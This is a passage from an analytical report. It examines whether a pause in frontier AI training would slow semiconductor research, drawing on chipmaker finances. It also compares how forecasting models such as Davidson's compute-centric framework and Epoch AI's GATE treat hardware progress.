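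ASML could probably also keep funding its research through a large fall in sales. In the second quarter of 2026, it had sales of €9.3 billion and a gross margin of 54%, and it put its research costs at €1.3 billion. If sales halved and the margin held, it would still have about €2.5 billion left after production costs. The margin would probably fall, though, because ASML would be spreading its fixed costs over fewer machines.

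Nvidia could still fund its current research if it lost most of its revenue, but not if it lost all of its AI revenue. At its current gross margin, about $12 billion of revenue a quarter, or 11% of its current total, would cover its operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which include research. Its sales outside data centers are only $8.2 billion a quarter. They would leave about $6.1 billion after production costs, less than the roughly $6.7 billion a quarter that Nvidia spent on research alone in the first half of its fiscal year.

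These calculations favor the technology-push side on whether companies could pay for research, but they do not show that companies would want to. In the demand-pull view, a company could cut research on a product that had no buyers, even if it had plenty of cash. If data center customers stopped buying accelerators, Nvidia would have little reason to design a new one every year, while TSMC would still expect phone makers to buy A14 chips.

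### What companies cut in a slump

TSMC's accounts offer a small test of whether chipmakers protect research when sales fall. In 2023, people bought fewer phones and computers, and growth in AI did not make up for the drop. TSMC reported second-quarter revenue 13.7% lower than a year earlier. The table combines several of the company's totals, so the earlier figures are approximate.

| Period | Capital spending per year | Research per year |
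|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 (average) | $33 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 2023 | $30 billion | $5.8 billion |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | $7.9 billion |

In 2023, TSMC cut spending on capacity but kept raising research spending. In July it expected to spend about $32 billion on buildings and machines that year, the low end of its earlier range (*Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q2 FY2023 Earnings Call*), and it ended up spending less. In the second quarter, it paid out NT$83 billion more than it took in, partly because of a large tax bill. Even so, Huang said the company was continuing to invest in research on its 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer processes (*Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*). The 2-nanometer process entered volume production on schedule in late 2025.

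Chipmakers have good reasons to cut spending on factories before research. TSMC spent $167 billion on buildings and machines over five years and $30 billion on research, so a modest cut to the larger budget saves more than a deep cut to the smaller one. A foundry can also postpone a factory. When an analyst asked about the schedule for TSMC's $265 billion of planned investment in Arizona, Wei answered that it would depend on the market. A delay to research is harder to make up, because a new process now takes five to seven years from the start of development to high-volume production.

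Intel and Samsung also kept investing through the slumps of 2001 and 2023, but like TSMC, they expected their customers to come back. Intel's recent history may better show how a chipmaker responds to a lasting drop in demand. After years of losing customers to rivals, it cut its research spending from $16.0 billion in 2023 to about $14 billion in 2025. But a company losing customers to a rival has a reason to spend more on catching up, which it wouldn't have if the market had disappeared.

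### Export controls as a test of a lost market

American export controls closed a large market to Nvidia for reasons unrelated to the quality of its chips, so in principle they are a better test of the market-size effect than an ordinary slump. In early 2025, buyers had spent billions of dollars on the H20, Nvidia's chip for China. By November 2026, Nvidia's outlook included no revenue from selling data center processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

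Nvidia did not spend less as a result. Its operating expenses rose by 57% over the year to October 2026, while its revenue doubled. This is weak evidence about what a halt would do, because buyers elsewhere more than replaced the lost sales. Computer makers similarly took the government's place when its chip purchases fell after 1967. Nvidia's case does show that a company can lose a whole country as a customer without slowing its research if the rest of its market is growing fast enough.

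In China, by contrast, the controls enlarged the market for domestic chip designers, who gained customers that could no longer buy the best American accelerators. Research spending by China's listed chip companies reached a record in 2025, as a demand-pull economist would expect. But the larger market alone can't explain the rise, because the Chinese government also wanted domestic chips for security, and some of the new research went into replacing foreign machines and designs that companies could no longer buy.

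A better test would compare several years of research budgets at American suppliers that relied heavily on Chinese buyers with those at similar suppliers that did not. Ideally, neither group would have profited from the AI boom.

### The fall in chip shares in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, investors began to doubt that AI companies would go on buying so many chips. Chip shares fell more than 10% for two months in a row, for the first time since 2008, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). They were still up 50% for the year at the end of October, as the analyst Stacy Rasgon noted in MarketWatch's *Chip stocks are suffering from a 'crisis of confidence'* (2026). On November 5, the main index of American-listed chip companies lost 12.25% in one day, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout*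 (2026).

No major chipmaker appears to have cut its research or investment plans in response by early December. The plans that companies announced or changed point mostly the other way:

| Company | Date | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | October 15 | Kept its 2026 capital budget at $60–64 billion |
| Nvidia | November 17 | Expected operating expenses to rise from $9.2 billion to about $11.0 billion in the next quarter |
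| Rapidus | December 3 | Delayed its AI chips to fiscal 2028 |
| Intel | December 4 | Planned to raise spending on new capacity |

Adjusted for the extra week in Nvidia's next quarter, the increase is closer to 11% than 20%. Rapidus, a Japanese company trying to start making 2-nanometer chips, is the only one on the list to announce a delay. DIGITIMES's *Rapidus量產踩煞車？* (2026) attributes the delay to the difficulty of making such advanced chips, not to weak demand.

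Intel is the most telling case because its poor results had helped set off the selling at the end of October. In July, *Intel says supply, not demand, is its ceiling* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the company had raised its 2026 capital budget above $20 billion. In December, *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Intel would spend even more on capacity, and that some customers were considering buying shares in the company or paying in advance to secure production. Customers would be unlikely to consider this if they expected demand to collapse.

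A fall in share prices alone is unlikely to have changed these plans so soon, because the largest chipmakers pay for research out of sales and don't need to issue shares. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in one quarter, three times its operating expenses. A low share price matters more for startups, which have to raise money before they have anything to sell.

Nvidia has also made $390 billion in purchase commitments to suppliers, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier. That is more than three years of its production costs at the current rate, though Nvidia expects to grow and so presumably plans to use up the commitments faster. If demand fell and suppliers held Nvidia to these commitments, foundries and memory makers would keep some of their AI revenue for a while, and Nvidia would bear the loss.

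The first real test may come in January 2027, when TSMC would normally announce its capital budget for the year. In October, the company said it was too early to give a figure, and analysts then expected $75 billion on average. A much lower budget would be the first sign that investors' doubts had affected spending on factories, but it would still provide little evidence about research.

456X Semi-AI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, reports that on November 13, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on accelerators by 19% for 2027, to $627 billion, and by 41% for 2029, to $796 billion. Spending would still rise, but much more slowly than SemiAnalysis had expected. Most of the cut comes from lower prices, and the forecast area of silicon shrinks far less. If the new forecast is right, Nvidia would lose much more revenue than TSMC or ASML, which would threaten work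 on chip design before work on the next process node.

### A training halt and a collapse in AI spending

A halt to frontier training would reduce chip revenue from AI less than a collapse of all AI spending would, because companies also use accelerators to run existing models. Wei attributes much of the recent growth in demand to AI agents, and people could keep using today's agents during a halt.

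As a rough comparison, suppose that training larger models accounts for a third of spending on accelerators, and that accelerators bring in 30% of TSMC's revenue. Nvidia's data center revenue stands in for its AI revenue. The last two columns use the drug studies' elasticities of 0.23 and 1.

| Company and event | Revenue lost | Innovation lost, elasticity 0.23 | Innovation lost, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
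| TSMC, training stops | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| TSMC, all accelerator sales stop | 30% | 8% | 30% |
| Nvidia, training stops | 31% | 8% | 31% |
| Nvidia, all data center sales stop | 93% | 46% | 93% |

A 10% loss is smaller than TSMC's fall in revenue in the second quarter of 2023, when it kept raising its research budget. So a halt limited to training would probably have little effect on the next process node, at least if companies kept buying chips for their existing models. They might not do so for long, because they are building data centers now partly in the expectation that better models will fill them, and a long halt would weaken that expectation.

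The losses from a complete collapse are also uncertain in both directions. TSMC would lose orders for the CPUs and networking chips that go into AI data centers, so it could lose well over 30% of its revenue. But AI orders currently hold back other sales. Dow Jones' *Semiconductor Stocks Fall as Intel Earnings Trigger Broad Tech Selloff* (2026) reports that Intel expects a long slowdown in personal computers, mostly because memory has become so expensive, and that TSMC sees the same problem in other consumer products. If AI companies stopped buying memory, its price would fall, people would buy more computers and phones, and TSMC would win back some revenue. Memory makers would also sell more chips to computer makers, but at prices far below those that now pay for their research and new factories.

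## How AI forecasting models treat hardware progress

Forecasting AI from the amount of computation available requires an estimate of how fast chips will improve. Some forecasters assume a fixed path for hardware progress, so changes in AI revenue don't affect it in their models. Others calculate it from research spending. The two methods can give similar forecasts while the AI boom lasts but very different ones if it halts.

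### Models that take hardware progress as given

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, which builds on Cotra's work, her best guess was that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years until it neared a maximum. In her model, this growth depends only on time. Spending on training runs is a separate input, so a user could set it to zero for ten years and FLOP per dollar would still increase 16-fold.

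AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will take over coding and then AI research. The model uses a preset path for computing power, which combines better chips with bigger budgets. Growth slows over time because AI Futures Project expects limits on chip production, investment and energy. The model leaves out AI speeding up hardware research or chip production, though one of its forecasters thinks a year of such speedup might be enough to make a substantial difference.

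*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, gives figures for a similar path. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and doubles in 2030, then its growth slows to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. METR says the later part of this path approximates the one in the AI Futures Model.

The forecast changes that AI Futures Project lists in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concern how quickly AI is getting better at coding, not how quickly chips improve. Its mid-year revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), deals with revenue and uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the people who use it.

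In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled a slowdown in spending but assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. They used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. In their forecast, AI that succeeds half the time at tasks taking a person a month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The hardware assumption is reasonable if only OpenAI slows down, but the delay would be longer if every AI company did and chipmakers cut research in response.

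### Models that calculate it from research

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. In Davidson's model, the effective computation behind the largest training run is the product of software quality, FLOP per dollar, and dollars spent. Chip research raises FLOP per dollar, and AI speeds up that research as it automates more of the work.

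However, Davidson set the path of research spending in this model himself, rather than having chipmakers decide it. Spending grows by about 4–5% a year until governments and large companies "wake up" to AI's economic potential, and by about 17% a year after that. So a user who wants to study a halt has to decide how far research spending would fall.

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner divides the economy's resources among consumption, chips, research and other investment to make people as well off as possible over time. Research therefore responds to how useful AI is expected to be. But in the standard version the planner has perfect foresight, so it would have good reason to keep funding chip research through a temporary halt, whereas a real chipmaker would not know whether its customers were coming back.

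| Model | Hardware progress | What drives it | Effect of lower AI spending on hardware progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Input | The calendar, up to a maximum | None |
| Davidson, 2023 | Output | Cumulative chip research | None, unless the user also lowers research |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Output | Yearly research spending, chosen by the planner | Depends on what the planner expects |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Input, as part of total computing power | A preset path that slows over time | None, unless the user changes the path |
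| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Input | The 2018–2025 trend | None |
| METR, 2026 | Input, as part of total computing power | A preset path that slows over time | None, unless the user changes the path |

### Davidson's rule

Davidson's rule is that each doubling of cumulative research brings r doublings of FLOP per dollar. Cumulative research is everything the industry has ever spent on research, adjusted for inflation. In growth rates, the rule becomes

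growth of FLOP per dollar = r × growth of cumulative research

and r is one growth rate divided by the other:

| Period | r | Yearly growth of FLOP per dollar | Yearly growth of cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

These are continuously compounded rates, so 28% means a rise of about 32% over a year and a doubling every 2.5 years. Davidson used the GPU figure, r = 5.2, as his central estimate. At that value, doubling all the chip research ever done would multiply FLOP per dollar by about 37. His full model lowers r towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

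The rule is equivalent to the model of Bloom and colleagues, with r equal to 1/β. Their β of 0.19 for transistor density corresponds to an r of about 5.2, the same as Davidson's figure for GPUs. The match is partly luck, because they measured researchers and density, while he measured dollars and FLOP per dollar. But the two estimates are not independent, because he took his research data from them and extended it past 2015 at the recent growth rate.

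The estimates of r rest on limited data. For the first three rows, Davidson read FLOP per dollar off a chart in Cotra's report for 1970, 2008 and 2018 only. The GPU row compares progress in GPUs with research on all kinds of chips, but GPU research has grown much faster than chip research as a whole. By Davidson's figures, Nvidia's research budget grew by 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. If cumulative GPU research grew at the same rate, r would be 2 instead of 5.2.

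Davidson thinks a narrow count, covering only research on AI chips, is probably more relevant over short periods, when designers can still adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI. Over longer periods, progress also depends on broad fields such as materials science. In a halt, the choice of count matters mainly because it affects what share of the counted research would disappear. A halt could plausibly halve research on AI accelerators, but halving all chip research would take a much larger shock.

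### Chip prices in Davidson's estimate

Davidson also ignores changes in the price of a given chip, although he expects demand for AI to push it up. He treats FLOP per dollar as if it meant FLOP per chip, which keeps temporary shortages out of his forecasts of technical progress. But he estimated r from market prices, which include the seller's markup.

If the markup on GPUs doubled between 2006 and 2022, FLOP per dollar of production cost would have grown by roughly 32% a year, about 4 percentage points faster than FLOP per dollar of price, and r would be 6.0. A falling markup would have the opposite effect. Changes in the markup are a smaller source of error than the choice of which research to count.

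### GATE's equation

GATE describes hardware efficiency H as the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware can perform. It grows according to

growth of H = θ · H^(−φ) · I^λ

where I is yearly spending on hardware research.

- θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. Epoch AI chose 0.192, which makes H grow by 27.5% a year at the start.
- H^(−φ) makes progress harder as chips get better. With φ at 0.0769, each doubling of H lowers its growth rate by about 5%.
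- I^λ is the effect of research. With λ at 0.14, doubling research raises the growth rate by only about 10%.

Epoch AI starts H at 10^18 operations per year per dollar, based on an H100 that costs about $40,000. It starts research spending at $100 billion a year, which it extrapolated from Intel's budget by assuming that about 100 companies do significant hardware research. This estimate is close to the 2023 industry total implied by TechInsights' figures.

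The full equation has another factor, which falls from 1 to 0 as H approaches a physical ceiling of 10^23. The ceiling is 100,000 times the starting level, so H would take about 40 years to reach it at one doubling every 2.5 years. The factor starts to slow growth immediately, and it cuts the growth rate by 20% once H has risen tenfold, which is a fifth of the way to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale.

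The value of λ matters most for a halt, and it comes from software rather than hardware. Epoch AI started from an estimate of 0.4 for the effect of more research labor on the chess program Stockfish, for which the data were unusually good. It then multiplied this by 0.35, to allow for money increasing research labor less than proportionally, and got 0.14. Its range for λ is very wide, from 0.0625 to 1.

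The default values also seem inconsistent. In this equation, λ divided by φ corresponds to Davidson's r, which he estimated at 5.2. Epoch AI chose φ by dividing 0.4 by 5.2, but then set λ to 0.14, so its defaults imply an r of only 1.8. Davidson measured research in dollars, so his estimate already covers the step from money to labor. To match 5.2 with λ at 0.14, φ would have to be about 0.027. With the defaults, hardware progress in GATE slows more than his estimate implies.

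### Halving research in both models

Suppose a halt to AI training leads chipmakers to halve their research at once and keep it there. In Davidson's rule, the yearly addition to cumulative research drops from 5.4% to 2.7% of the existing total. FLOP per dollar then grows by 5.2 × 2.7%, or about 14% a year, instead of 28%. After three years, cumulative research is 8.1% higher than at the start, and the gain in FLOP per dollar is

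1.081^5.2 = 1.5

compared with 2.3 if research had kept growing as before.

In GATE, halving research multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.14), or 0.91, so growth falls from 27.5% to about 25% a year and the three-year gain falls from 2.2-fold to 2.0-fold. The next table applies both models to other cases. The GATE figures include the ceiling and hold research to the stated path instead of letting the planner choose it.

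| Research spending after the halt begins | Davidson's rule, 3 years | Davidson's rule, 10 years | GATE, 3 years | GATE, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 5.4% a year | 2.3 times | 16 times | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| Stops growing | 2.2 times | 9.4 times | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Halves and stays there | 1.5 times | 3.5 times | 2.0 times | 8.0 times |
| Falls by 90% and stays there | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 5.6 times |

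The models give fairly similar results when research spending stops growing, but very different results when it is cut deeply. Davidson's simple rule is equivalent to setting λ at 1, the top of Epoch AI's range, because each dollar of research adds the same amount to the total however much the industry spends that year. If λ is also 1 in GATE, halving research spending gives gains of 1.5 times after three years and 3.4 times after ten, almost the same as under Davidson's rule. If λ is 0.4, the chess program's value, the gains are 1.8 and 6.0 times.

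GATE's default is hard to believe for very deep research cuts. Under it, chips would still become 5.6 times better in ten years after the industry had dismissed most of its engineers, but the next process node probably needs a large minimum of research. Davidson's rule may underestimate progress after moderate cuts, since companies would try to drop their least promising projects first, and some of the work they dropped would have duplicated a rival's.

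The value of r has almost no effect on how much a cut in research slows progress at first. Because r is calculated by dividing observed progress by observed research growth, halving research in Davidson's rule always halves the starting rate of progress, whether r is 2 or 7. An estimate of λ would help most in predicting the effect of a halt, but nobody has a good one for chips.

### Delays and purchases

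In both models, research improves chips as soon as companies pay for it. In reality, a new accelerator takes two to three years to reach data centers, and a new process node takes longer. The lag of more than ten years that Davidson describes is the time it takes for faster growth in yearly research to show up fully in the cumulative total, not the time between an experiment and a product.

If a three-year delay is added to Davidson's rule, chips would still improve 2.3-fold during the first three years of a halt, even with research halved, because companies would already have done the work behind those products. If research recovered after three years, the slowdown in chip progress would arrive just as training resumed. After ten years of halved research, chips would have improved 5.7-fold, compared with 3.5-fold without the delay. The calculation with no delay therefore exaggerates how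 much a halt would reduce the overhang during the halt.

Neither model includes learning by doing, although production experience has considerably lowered the cost of memory chips. In both models, lower chip sales have no direct effect on hardware efficiency as long as research continues. In GATE, buying fewer chips even makes each one cheaper, because the model adds a cost for expanding the stock of computing power quickly. This added cost accounts for shortages like that of 2026 but not for the longer-term savings from larger volumes.

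The cost of rapid expansion would also limit a jump at the end of a halt. With Epoch AI's default values, adding as much computing power in a year as already exists costs about ten times the normal price of the hardware. This estimate is probably much too high, because total AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, which by the same formula would have cost about 20 times the normal price, or $800,000 for a $40,000 chip.

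GATE is more useful on hardware that companies already own. In the model, research improves only new chips, and the existing stock shrinks by 30% a year. If AI companies bought nothing for three years, they would have about 40% of their computing power left. The 30% figure is based on GPU failures in a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, so newer chips may last longer. A complete stop in purchases would still reduce computing power during the halt, even if research kept improving chips, so the overhang would depend on how many new chips developers could buy afterwards.

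### Research or time

Both models rest on a period in which research spending rose nearly every year, so the data can't show how much of the progress would have happened anyway. Suppose part of the growth in FLOP per dollar comes from research and part, c, from the passage of time alone:

28% = r × 5.4% + c

Three pairs of values all fit the GPU data exactly: r at 5.2 with c at zero, r at 2.6 with c at 14%, and r at zero with c at the whole 28%. If research halved, FLOP per dollar would rise 1.5-fold over three years and 3.5-fold over ten in the first case, 1.9-fold and 7.5-fold in the second, and 2.3-fold and 16-fold in the third. GATE's default λ gives results close to the second case, so choosing it has much the same effect as assuming that half of hardware progress needs no research.

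Davidson's table contains one change that might have separated the effect of research from the effect of time. Growth in cumulative research slowed from 8.5% a year before 2008 to 5.4% afterwards. If r had stayed at 7.1, FLOP per dollar would have grown by 38% a year, but it grew by only 23%. Slower research growth can therefore explain at most part of the slowdown. Dennard scaling ended at about the same time, which probably explains much of the rest, and it makes the episode a poor test of how research affects hardware progress.

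The AI boom offers a newer test of Davidson's rule. Davidson expected research to grow slowly until AI drew wide attention, and hardware progress to keep slowing during the 2020s. Instead, chip companies raised their research spending by roughly 46% between 2020 and 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. With the higher spending, Davidson's rule gives growth of about 35–40% a year, depending on the inflation adjustment. That is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range of 36% to 66%, so more research could explain a good part of the faster progress. But AI companies were also buying chips designed much more closely for their needs, which may have contributed too.
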